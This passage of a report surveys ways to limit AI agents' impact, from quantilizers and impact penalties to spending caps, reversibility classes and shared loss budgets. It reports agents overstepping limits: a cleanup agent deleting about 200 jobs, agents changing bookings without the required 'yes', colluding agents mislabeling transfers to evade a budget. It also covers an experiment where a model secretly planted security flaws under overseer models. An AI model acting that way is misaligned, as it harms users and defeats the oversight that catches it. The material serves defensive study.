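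*explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion of Taylor's paper, gives most emphasis to the theorem that no other method can do better than quantilizing if a designer knows only that the trusted distribution has a limited expected cost. It also mentions a simpler method that is almost as good: draw N actions from the trusted distribution and take the best. With N = 100, this also makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution. The discussion adds that companies already do something related when they train language models on human feedback, by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

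A broad technical review, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), predicts that limiting optimisation in this way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the safe parts. The objection is fair for an agent that has to find new solutions, since a quantilizer seldom does anything its trusted buyers would hardly ever do. It matters less for routine purchasing, where most companies would be satisfied with an agent that did as well as a good buyer's best 1% of orders.

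### Penalties for language-model agents

Neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation transfers directly to an agent that writes code or sends emails, because nobody can list all the states of a company. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied side effects in language-model agents mostly by testing finished agents, and less often by training agents to avoid them.

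*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for harm on agents that do favours for one another while working for different teams. Some of the favours were traps that could harm an absent team. The penalty cut the rate of this harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer of the favours requested, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from helping less. The alternative was to tell agents afterwards which of their edits had broken something, and the results suggest that this can help them keep doing favours in safer ways.

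Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the problem of choosing λ. They keep the shape of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models that score each proposed action. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each is. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
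2. Each overseer scores every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the default.
3. The program takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.
4. Someone observes whether the action did harm, and the program updates λ.

The update is λ(new) = λ + η(loss − α), where α is the share of actions that the operator allows to be harmful, η is the step size, and the loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one, and λ levels off when 5% of actions are harmful.

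This makes the price behave like a cap on the long-run rate. If λ starts at zero and some value λ* is high enough to make the agent always choose the default, the share of harmful actions after n actions is at most

α + (λ*/η + 1)/n.

If λ* is 3, the extra term after n actions is 11/n, which falls from 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions to 0.4 after 3,000. The proof makes no assumption about the situations the agent will meet, whereas the fisheries models assumed that the future would resemble the past.

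In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, and the most basic fix served as the safe default. Half the time, the model was secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers, all running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each fix and four random files from the project.

| Method | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
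|---|---|---|
| Always the basic fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates come very close to their targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. An operator who ignored them and chose at random, using the thorough fix 9% of the time and the basic one otherwise, would also have had a flaw rate of 5% and solved about 13.5% of the problems. Across all the targets that Overman and Bayati report, their method solves only one to four more problems out of 300 than this kind of random choice. When the overseers cannot tell good fixes from bad ones, the method still meets its target by using the default more often.

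The method did better in two text-adventure games in which some choices are unethical. In one, with a target of 10%, it cut violations from 30% to 8.2% of choices and kept 76% of the reward, while a similar lottery kept about 69%. When the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20% to 80%, the method's flaw rate stayed at 6.1%, against a target of 5%, while the flaw rate of a rival system based on majority votes rose to 18.2%.

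In another of their tests, which resembles a fishery, an agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent with an adjustable λ earned 70 points and one with a fixed λ earned 62, at about the same rate of harmful steps. In a pair of sample runs, the agent with the adjustable λ did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more in total. The target counted only whether a step did any harm, so the controller did not respond to the amount.

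A 5% target permits harm in one action out of 20, which may be tolerable for late deliveries but not for deleted databases. Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to rare catastrophes. The method also needs a default that is always safe. Above all, someone has to find out whether each action did harm. The experimenters knew because they had planted the flaws themselves. Finding out up to D actions late adds D/n to the bound after n actions. If the manufacturer learned about the harm from an order 60 orders later, the guarantee after 300 orders would be 20 percentage points weaker.

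### The agent's own model of the world

In the original proposals, the agent itself calculates how much impact it will have. This is like having trawler skippers assess the fish stock and then taxing them based on their own assessment. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI able to modify itself might change the part of itself that estimates impact.

The penalty can also fail without any cheating by the agent. *Low impact*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an agent that learns more physics and realises that everything it does will eventually move every air molecule on Earth. If all actions have the maximum impact, the penalty no longer affects which one the agent picks, so an agent that had been safe would become unsafe as it learned more.

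One reply is to count only foreseeable effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different futures, so that disturbances the agent did not cause average out and the agent is not penalized for a butterfly effect on the weather. This is sensible, but it may allow an agent to release a poison as long as it does not know who would be hurt, a concern raised on Arbital. Using outside overseers, as Overman and Bayati do, better addresses the worry about self-modification, because the agent no longer evaluates its own work. But the overseers may know less than the agent, and in the software experiment they could add little when they saw only four files.

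### Which changes count

Lindner and colleagues doubt that penalising impact can spare designers from having to list everything people value, though that is its appeal. They describe a chemical plant whose agent is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The agent will prefer releasing a kilogram of poison to releasing two kilograms of oxygen, and changing the penalty's weight, λ, only makes it run the plant more or less. A similar example on Arbital involves an agent that cures cancer. People want the cure to lower the death rate, but an agent that minimises its effect on the death rate might kill enough people to keep it constant.

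The main reply is that most harms destroy many kinds of options. A broken machine hinders nearly any goal that involves the factory, so a penalty based on even random auxiliary goals will reflect the loss. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in one of their gridworlds. But the difference between poison and oxygen lies in their effects on people, which a random goal may not reflect. A designer can choose auxiliary goals that do, but must then specify values again.

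*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explicitly defines catastrophe in terms of human values. Its two reference points are the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent and the much lower value of a world unrelated to human preferences. The closer an agent brings the world to the second value, the worse the catastrophe. If the two values were 100 and 0, a broken vase might leave the world at 99.99, while a disaster might leave it at 30. The definition is useful for proving theorems about how bad a mistake can be, but an operator who could calculate those values would have little need for a penalty.

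Arbital suggests a more modest use of the measure, which is to rank a plan's effects by size and let people decide which large ones are acceptable. This seems the most practical option for now, because even a crude measure can be enough to pick out the three orders in 100 that a manager should look at.

### Several agents at once

Suppose the manufacturer runs two purchasing agents, and each will place a harmful order if the other does not. Each compares its action with doing nothing, finds that the order would go out anyway, and calculates its impact as zero. The harm happens, and neither agent receives a penalty. This is worse than the mackerel example, in which each party at least bore a third of the loss it caused.

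Armstrong and Levinstein found a use for the same loophole. Two AIs could deflect an asteroid with a laser if one supplied the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each would assume that the other was switched off, and would therefore expect the laser to miss and its own answer to change nothing. This works only while neither can detect that the other is running.

They also recognised that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, so they proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. They call this a patch rather than a principled solution, and worry that people stop patching an idea once no one can think of another objection, which may happen before the idea is safe.

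## Spending and action limits on deployed AI agents

A company that rents an AI model usually cannot retrain it with an impact penalty, but it can limit an agent from outside, as fisheries managers limit a fleet. Many of these limits apply to spending, because providers already meter it. Spending limits can still fail, because software often learns what a call to a model costs only after making it, and several agents can spend the same money at once. Limits on harmful actions are harder to set, because someone has to judge which actions matter.

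### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 cases in which agents ran up unexpected costs between 2023 and April 2026. Khan, an independent researcher, searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents, using terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit". Of 167 candidate reports, 110 met the criteria: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 admissions by developers that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and five borderline cases.

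| Type of problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 |
| The software reports costs wrongly or not at all | 22 |
| Each call sends the model more and more text | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 |
| The software has no budget control | 12 |
| An agent delegates to several others at once | 11 |
| The software silently ignores a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media use far more tokens than expected | 6 |

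These counts are rough. A second person sorted the same reports and agreed only moderately with the first (a score of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

One user reported losing about $2,150, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days because of a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Larger losses may never reach a public issue tracker. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats an account of two agents that spent eleven days in late 2025 asking each other for clarification. Their operators found out when a $47,000 bill arrived.

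Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. Of a further 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to costs, 12 had similar reports. Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of hearing about it, but in every overrun in the catalogue, at least one user had paid before anyone acted.

### Alerts, caps and reservations

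The simplest control is an alert, which notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold but does not stop the agent. The eleven-day loop cost about $178 an hour on average. If an alert had gone out on a Friday evening and no one had read it for 60 hours, the two agents would have spent about $10,700 more.

A spending cap checked only after each call stops the agent one call late. The program adds each call's cost to a running total when the call returns and refuses further calls once the total reaches the cap, so an agent that has spent $9.90 of a $10 cap can still make a 50-cent call. Some frameworks cap the number of turns instead, which limits spending only if every turn costs about the same. In one of Khan's tests, spending under a turn limit reached almost 14 times the intended amount.

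A program can also reserve money before it spends. It calculates the most the next call could cost from the length of the request and the longest answer allowed, then deducts that amount from the balance, or refuses the call if the balance is too small. Once the actual cost is known, it returns any unused money to the balance.

Khan compared a reserving program of this kind with five existing controls, using a two-cent cap and a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly. Each existing control overspent in all 30 of its runs, while the reserving program never did. The 30 runs were almost identical, so they amount to little more than one observation, but the reserving program also never overspent in 160 runs that varied more. The tiny cap makes the difference look more important than it usually is. With a single agent, a cap checked after spending overshoots by at most one call, which hardly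 matters if the budget is $200 a day.

Reserving also leaves money unused, as a buffer in a fishery leaves fish uncaught. Khan's default estimate was on average 6.2 times the actual cost. In one trial, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the program refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks, but the program required roughly one cent to be free before starting each one. Counting tokens exactly removes most of this waste but delays every call by a second or more.

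The method is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. Providers bill for the hidden reasoning, but the limit on answer length does not cover it, so a call can cost more than the program reserved. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control.

### Parallel sub-agents

The first two controls work less well when an agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents that run at the same time. Ten sub-agents spend about ten times as much as one before someone reads an alert, and all ten may have a call under way when their total passes the cap. Reserving can also fail if the program checks the balance in one step and deducts from it in another, because several sub-agents can pass the check before any of them has deducted its share.

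Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that each had one call to make. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent) but was estimated beforehand at 31.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checks the balance first and records its cost afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Each reserves its estimate, one sub-agent at a time | 60 | 1 | 23 |
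| The parent divides the budget into three | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The parent divides the budget into three | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the first row, all three sub-agents saw a balance of 60, which was enough for any one of them, so they all went ahead. In the second row, the first reservation left 29, too little for another. If the other two had waited for the first call to finish, the balance would have risen to 37 and one more could have run. In the third row, each sub-agent had 20 units and needed 31, so none could start.

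Dividing the budget prevents double spending because the parent agent gives up whatever it hands over. Ye and Tan state the general rule that the budgets an agent delegates may not add up to more than its own. The mackerel states have no such rule. In software, the rule takes a few lines of code, though programmers can still get it wrong. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a program that moves a sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's balance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could hand over minus $50 and end up with $150.

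The drawback of dividing the budget is that every sub-agent needs its own spare money. In another of Khan's trials, four sub-agents drew on a common pool of five cents and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, or 23 in all. If each had received a quarter of the money, with the same costs as in the trial with 40 tasks, it could have made only two calls before its balance fell below the one cent needed to start another. The four would have made eight calls in total. A common pool with proper reservations leaves less money unused, but fixed shares stop one sub-agent from taking most of it.

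Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks. All eight could cap an agent's turns and running time, but none had a built-in dollar budget or a rule for delegating one.

### Agents' forecasts of their own use

An operator who reserves money for each call still does not know whether the budget will cover the whole job. The agent could help by forecasting how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models from several companies could do this. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require several searches, real software problems, and 24 simulated weeks of running a warehouse.

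The researchers first let each agent work without a budget and recorded what it used. They then replayed the run and stopped after every turn to ask the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. Each model did 128 runs of every task except the software problems, for which it did 64.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models' predicted cost ranges were too low more often than too high. The best result on successful runs was Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the warehouse task, where its ranges contained the true figure 50% of the time. Qwen3-235B's ranges never contained it on the search questions. Models that were better at a task were not much better at forecasting its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered fewer correctly, gave better ranges.

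The models also predicted failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run the first time the model called the task impossible would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

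Whether stopping runs early is worthwhile depends on how much a finished task is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $10 each and 40 of them fail. Stopping early might save $200 of the $400 spent on failures, but also end three runs that would have succeeded. The operator gains if each success is worth less than about $67, which is the $200 saved divided by the three successes lost.

An operator can partly correct a forecast that is always wrong in the same direction. If an agent's past jobs cost 40% more than it forecast, the operator can add 40% to its next forecast. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes in this way would also have exposed the overestimates of northern cod. The operator would need to recalculate the correction for each new model and kind of work, because the size of the bias varied. Training also improves forecasts, but the improvement does not carry over well to other tasks.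 Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the box puzzle until its ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. When they tried trained models on a different task, the models kept only 17–36% of their score.

### Dividing a budget among tasks

Even an agent that has been told its budget may spend it on the wrong things. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving a model six problems and one shared budget. The problems come from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and the model works either with or without tools. The budget is 20% or 80% of what the model uses without a limit.

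The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to work out, with hindsight, how each model could best have divided its budget. The main results cover 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting for six leading models. The hindsight division scored higher than the model's own in 71 of them and tied in the other. Without tools, models solved on average 1.16 fewer problems out of six than the best division would have allowed.

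No agent has hindsight, so some of this gap is unavoidable. A fairer comparison is with an equal split of the budget, which needs no judgement. With the larger budget and no tools, an equal split beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both figures). This comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

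Every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first even though the order was random, which is harder to explain away. Under the tighter budget, the models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. They seem to use their budget on whatever comes first, much as boats race to catch fish when a quota isn't divided among them.

Wang and colleagues tried making agents look at every problem before spending more on any of them. In programming, where agents can run their code to see quickly which attempts are promising, this helped all three models tested, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.6 to 4.1 out of six. In mathematics, it lowered two of the three scores.

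Another solution is to have a model estimate how much better each part of a project would get with more money, then use a standard algorithm to find the best split. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a system that works this way. It preserved more of the project's quality than letting a model divide the money directly, and its advantage grew as the budget shrank.

Developers can also train an agent to stay within whatever budget it receives. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models while telling them at every turn how much of their budget remained. Models penalized for overspending finished more tasks within budget than models trained only to succeed, including with budgets they had not seen before. A fixed penalty for any overspending, whether or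 not the agent finished the task, generally produced the highest compliance. An operator would still need an outside cap, because training makes overspending less common but does not prevent it entirely.

### Two hundred workloads in 90 seconds

None of these controls would have helped a team at Anthropic whose cleanup agent deleted other people's work. Sachin Malhotra, who works on the company's systems for testing and merging code, described the incident in a conference talk, *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026). (The token in the title is a login credential, not a unit of text.)

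An agent had listed the computing jobs it considered no longer useful and was preparing to delete them. One step in its command produced an empty result, which removed the filter that should have selected those jobs, so the command applied to every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs, and some of those may not have had a saved copy of their progress.

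The agent used Malhotra's own credential, so it did nothing he was not allowed to do himself. But a person deleting workloads by hand would probably have noticed the mistake long before the two-hundredth.

Suppose one of the deleted jobs had been training a model on 64 chips for five days, at $3 per chip per hour. Without a saved copy, the loss would be 64 × 120 × $3 = $23,040, more than ten times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue, from a command that costs less than a cent to run. If the job had saved its progress six hours before the deletion, the loss would be $1,152. The command is the same in both cases, so a limit based on the command alone would either allow both deletions or block both.

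### Limits on actions

After the deletion, a neighbouring team capped the number of deletions per hour. The cap applies separately to each type of resource and each namespace, a named section of the computing cluster. The agent can delete resources without permission until it reaches the cap, after which the system blocks further deletions until the allowance refills. People can bypass the cap in an emergency, but not from inside an agent's session.

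Malhotra estimates that a limit of this kind would have stopped the agent after a few tens of workloads. If the cap had been 20 an hour, the agent would have reached it in nine seconds, at more than two deletions a second. But if nobody had noticed, it could have deleted another 20 at the start of each hour, and all 200 would have been gone after nine hours. A limit that resets gives people time to step in, but it depends on someone noticing the problem.

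It also matters what the cap counts. If the 200 workloads had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, with ten in each, a cap of 20 per namespace would have stopped nothing. The agent would also have needed a cap on its total. (A similar problem arises between agents, which is the case for a fleet-wide account.)

Malhotra recommends alarms on the cumulative effect of an agent's actions, to catch problems in time. His team had an agent that opened an investigation whenever an automated test job failed, and an alarm that tracked the number of investigations per hour. One morning the number rose far above normal, and the alarm alerted the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked reasonable, but a single infrastructure fault had caused dozens of the failures. The team told the agent to look for a common cause first, and it then opened fewer duplicate investigations.

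The team made that change by adding advice to the text the agent reads. Malhotra says such advice works about 80% of the time, which is good enough to reduce duplicate investigations but not to prevent mass deletions. Sikaroudi tested whether an agent follows a written rule when users push against it. An airline's customer-service agent was told to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and simulated customers told it to stop asking and make the change. The agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with one model and in 29 of 128 runs with another.

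Sikaroudi then used software to withhold the tools for changing bookings until the customer had said "yes", and the violations stopped. The design guaranteed this result, because the same test for a "yes" controlled the tools and defined a violation. A reply of "yes, but not that one" would have passed the test. The more useful finding is how often the written rule failed and how hard the failures were to see. In one set of runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unauthorised change still received full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

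Another of Malhotra's rules is to give agents freedom only where mistakes are visible, because some errors go unnoticed. His team's agent may turn a disabled software test back on, since if that is a mistake, the test fails visibly and someone turns it off again. The agent may not turn a test off, because a mistake there could let a fault reach users while every check still passes. For the parts-buying agent, ordering too few screws is a visible error, unlike ordering slightly too many every week.

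Visibility alone is not enough. The 20 engineers must have soon noticed that their workloads were gone, but this did not bring the work back. Malhotra therefore adds an "undo test", which checks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and whether the damage would be acceptable if it got the action wrong. If either answer is no, the action needs a "second key", meaning approval from someone else. For example, an agent may turn a new feature on and off for the company's own staff, but it needs approval to release it to customers.

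All of these limits depend on knowing which agent is acting. If an agent could supply its own name, it could use up its allowance and continue under another name. At Anthropic, every request passes through a separate program that attaches the agent's identity. Any jobs the agent starts inherit the same label, so it cannot get a new allowance by renaming itself or starting more jobs.

### Reversibility classes

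To apply the undo test, someone must decide which actions an agent can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action. The examples for the parts-buying agent are this report's own.

| Class | Can the agent undo the action? | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Act freely | Look up a price |
| R1 | Yes, exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a draft order |
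| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Place an order with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Only with help from a person or an outside process, or with unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who can log in to the ordering system |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | Send a confidential price list to a supplier |

With help from AI, the researchers drafted a class for each of 536 tools that agents can use, putting 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The differences show that the definitions leave a lot of room for judgement. For example, one reviewer may count an automatic notification to outsiders as a disclosure while another ignores it. The comparison does not measure accuracy, since nobody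 knows the right answers, and two independent reviewers might agree even less.

Many tools already carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, which differed from those in their own draft for 118 of 481 tools. If agents had to ask permission to use tools classed R2 or higher, 20 tools would need permission under the draft but not under the hints, and 41 would need it under the hints but not under the draft.

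Classifying actions by reversibility is difficult partly because the same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit, but it also erased anything a colleague had written since. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A reversibility class assigned to a tool in advance therefore has to reflect the worst case, unless the program checks the circumstances each time.

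*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Before an agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. It blocks the action if any step scores below 0.8. For example, if the only way to undo a booking involves a fee, and the designers score that step at 0.75, the program blocks the booking. People still have to write down in advance which steps undo which actions, and the program does not test whether those steps would work.

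### What tight limits cost

A limit that stops an agent halfway can waste everything spent so far. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that users complain of spending much of their token allowance on answers that a usage cap cuts off. A tighter cap may not save money if the operator has to restart the job.

Blocking risky actions can also block useful ones. Kang and colleagues tested their program with six models in three kinds of customer service, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better at airline bookings, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Weaker agents may lose less because more of their blocked actions are mistakes. The scores measure the limit's effect on task performance but not the harm it prevents, so they are not enough to judge whether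 the limit is worthwhile.

Better instructions may recover some of the loss. In Sikaroudi's first test, the restricted agent passed 105 of 128 runs and the unrestricted agent passed 112, a gap that could be due to chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the unrestricted agent passed, the restricted agent had given up after repeated refusals and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the restricted agent to explain why it needed a "yes" and ask again. In the next test, it passed 22 of 50 tasks and the unrestricted agent passed 20, though that test also used a different model.

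Requiring approval avoids blocking useful work, but it takes up people's attention. Malhotra warns that if an agent cannot delete anything, a person ends up pressing Enter for it. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often different rules would have required approval in recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs included 1,209 harmless ones and 29 attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action.

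| Rule for asking | Requests in harmless runs | Attacks stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only for the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| For anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| By reversibility class, and before sending data out after reading any | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Under the last rule, 85% of the harmless runs that succeeded would have included at least one request for approval. A company with 100 such tasks a day would receive about 157 requests, nearly all for actions that were fine. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take about an hour and 20 minutes a day. The study does not measure how carefully people would answer, but someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. In a small example from the researchers' own review, Sufi approved most of the AI's suggested ratings in batches, and some turned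 out to be wrong, including one for a search tool that can also write files.

Which actions need approval can matter more than the number of requests. The last rule in the table generated only nine more requests than the one above it and caught 11 more attacks. It caught all 11 because it treated web pages as a possible source of exposure, but 29 attacks are too few to predict how the rule would perform elsewhere. An operator can also reduce requests by letting the agent take a limited number of minor actions without approval, as the hourly deletion cap does. Reviewers then have more time to read each remaining request.

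## A shared budget for irreversible effects across many agents

Agents that each obey their own limits can still do too much damage together, as the mackerel fleets do within their national quotas. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose preventing this with one running account of the irreversible harm that an owner's agents cause.

The main example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and has limits on how often it may order and how much it may spend per order, which is up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. Then a price alert reaches all fifty agents at once, and each has a good reason to buy immediately. If every agent placed one order at its cap, the company would commit $2.5 million without any agent breaking a rule.

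### Charging for residual loss

A bad order seldom costs its full price, because the company can cancel it, return the goods or resell them. The budget therefore counts only the residual loss, the part of the order's value that the company can't recover. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but it loses more than 52% on one order in 20. The program charges the budget 52% of every order's value, the 95th percentile of loss.

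For a typical order of $15,000, the expected residual loss is 0.25 × $15,000 = $3,750 and the charge is 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800. A budget of $250,000 covers 32 such orders, which use $249,600. Their expected loss is 32 × $3,750 = $120,000, or 48% of what the company can tolerate. The charge grows with uncertainty, like the percentile buffers in fisheries law. If the company always recovered exactly 75%, the charge would be $3,750 per order and the budget would cover 66 orders.

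A percentile is a poor measure of rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th percentile loss is zero, so every agent could take it without using any of the shared budget. Under expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, the action would use $800,000 of the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the percentile because operators know it and it takes little computation to simulate, and they say the design would work with other measures.

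### From proposal to confirmation

The agent never sets its own price. A separate program handles each order in six steps:

1. The agent proposes the order.
2. The program identifies the type of action from the tool and the online service that the agent is calling, and ignores the agent's own description. If it cannot tell, it assumes the most expensive type that fits.
3. It calculates the charge.
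4. It checks three accounts: the agent's, the account of the workflow (the larger job that the agent is part of) and the owner's.
5. If the charge fits in all three, the program reserves it in all three. Otherwise it refuses the order or asks a person.
6. When the order goes through, the program confirms the charge. If the agent cancels the order or the company recovers the loss, it refunds the charge.

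Here is how the $15,000 order might affect the accounts, with invented figures for the agent and workflow limits and for all the balances:

| Account | Limit | Used before the order | Used after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $25,000 | $12,000 | $19,800 |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $85,000 | $92,800 |
| Owner | $250,000 | $240,000 | $247,800 |

An identical order from another agent would take the owner's account to $255,600, so the program would refuse it even if that agent had bought nothing all day. Steps 4 and 5 happen as a single operation to prevent double spending. When a person approves a refused order, the charge goes to a separate account for exceptions, and the ordinary limit doesn't change.

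The bookkeeping is fast. One reservation and confirmation took 2.6 microseconds in a test on a single machine. A real system would be slower, because it would have to save every charge to disk and coordinate several machines.

### A simulated price alert

The simulation divides the trading day into 1,000 steps. Normally each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, and the alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. Fifty agents therefore propose about 125 orders during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day. The table gives the average loss as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance.

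| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within tolerance | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

With fifty agents, the individual limits failed in all 300 runs and the shared budget failed in none. The figure of 48 is 20 times the figure for fifty agents only because there are 20 times as many agents while the tolerance stays at $250,000. A company that had grown that much could probably absorb a larger loss.

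The shared budget also limited theft. In one test, attackers split a transfer of $1.5 million into orders small enough to pass the individual limits, and all of it went through. Under the shared budget, only $459,000 went through. Transfers counted against the budget at 0.52 of their value, so that amount used about $239,000, nearly the whole budget. Splitting the orders more finely made no difference.

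A simpler control is a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once their observed losses reach the tolerance. When the breaker registered each loss instantly, total losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. That is arguably better than the shared budget, since the company gets about twice as many orders for a 3% overshoot. But when each loss registered 50 steps late, a delay as long as the alert, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with no breaker. A purchasing department would be closer to the delayed case, because the harm from a bad parts order may take weeks to appear.

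These results test the accounting but not the charges. The simulation drew each order's loss from the same distribution that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used to set its charge, so the charge was correct by construction. With correct charges and independent losses, the total loss from 32 orders will almost never reach twice its average, so the absence of overruns follows largely from these assumptions. The simulation cannot show whether anyone could work out the right charge for a real order, let alone for a deleted database or a leaked document. It also left out refunds, which makes the budget look more restrictive than it would be in practice.

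### Wrong prices and correlated losses

When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. The worked example helps explain why. Charged at 0.26 of its value, a $15,000 order uses $3,900 of the budget, so the budget allows 64 orders, with a total expected loss of $240,000. That is just under the tolerance, so ordinary bad luck can push actual losses over it. Doubling the budget, which has the same effect as halving the charges, caused overruns in up to 33% of runs.

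Nobody would notice from the account that charges were too low, because the balance would still be within its limit. Charges that are too high are easier to spot, because people would soon complain about blocked purchases. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through. Operators who have to guess the charge should therefore guess high.

The more serious failure occurs when the alert also makes each order more costly. For example, if every company is buying the same part at an inflated price, the surplus may be hard to resell when the price falls. In one test, average recovery during the alert fell from 75% to 25%, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

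At the usual charge, each dollar of budget spent in normal conditions adds an expected loss of 0.25/0.52 = $0.48, while each dollar spent during such an alert adds 0.75/0.52 = $1.44. The expected total loss exceeds the tolerance once orders placed during the alert use more than about 54% of the budget.

The program could solve this by raising the charges as soon as the alert begins. With a delay of five steps, overruns still occurred in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never raising them. In ten steps, fifty agents propose about 25 orders, which at $15,000 each use 78% of the budget.

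The program can also get the type of action wrong. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge, they moved up to $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. But dropping the types and charging everything at face value would let through less business. On a mixture of refundable and final orders, the budget with types let through 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value, though this advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

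### Blocked orders and slow campaigns

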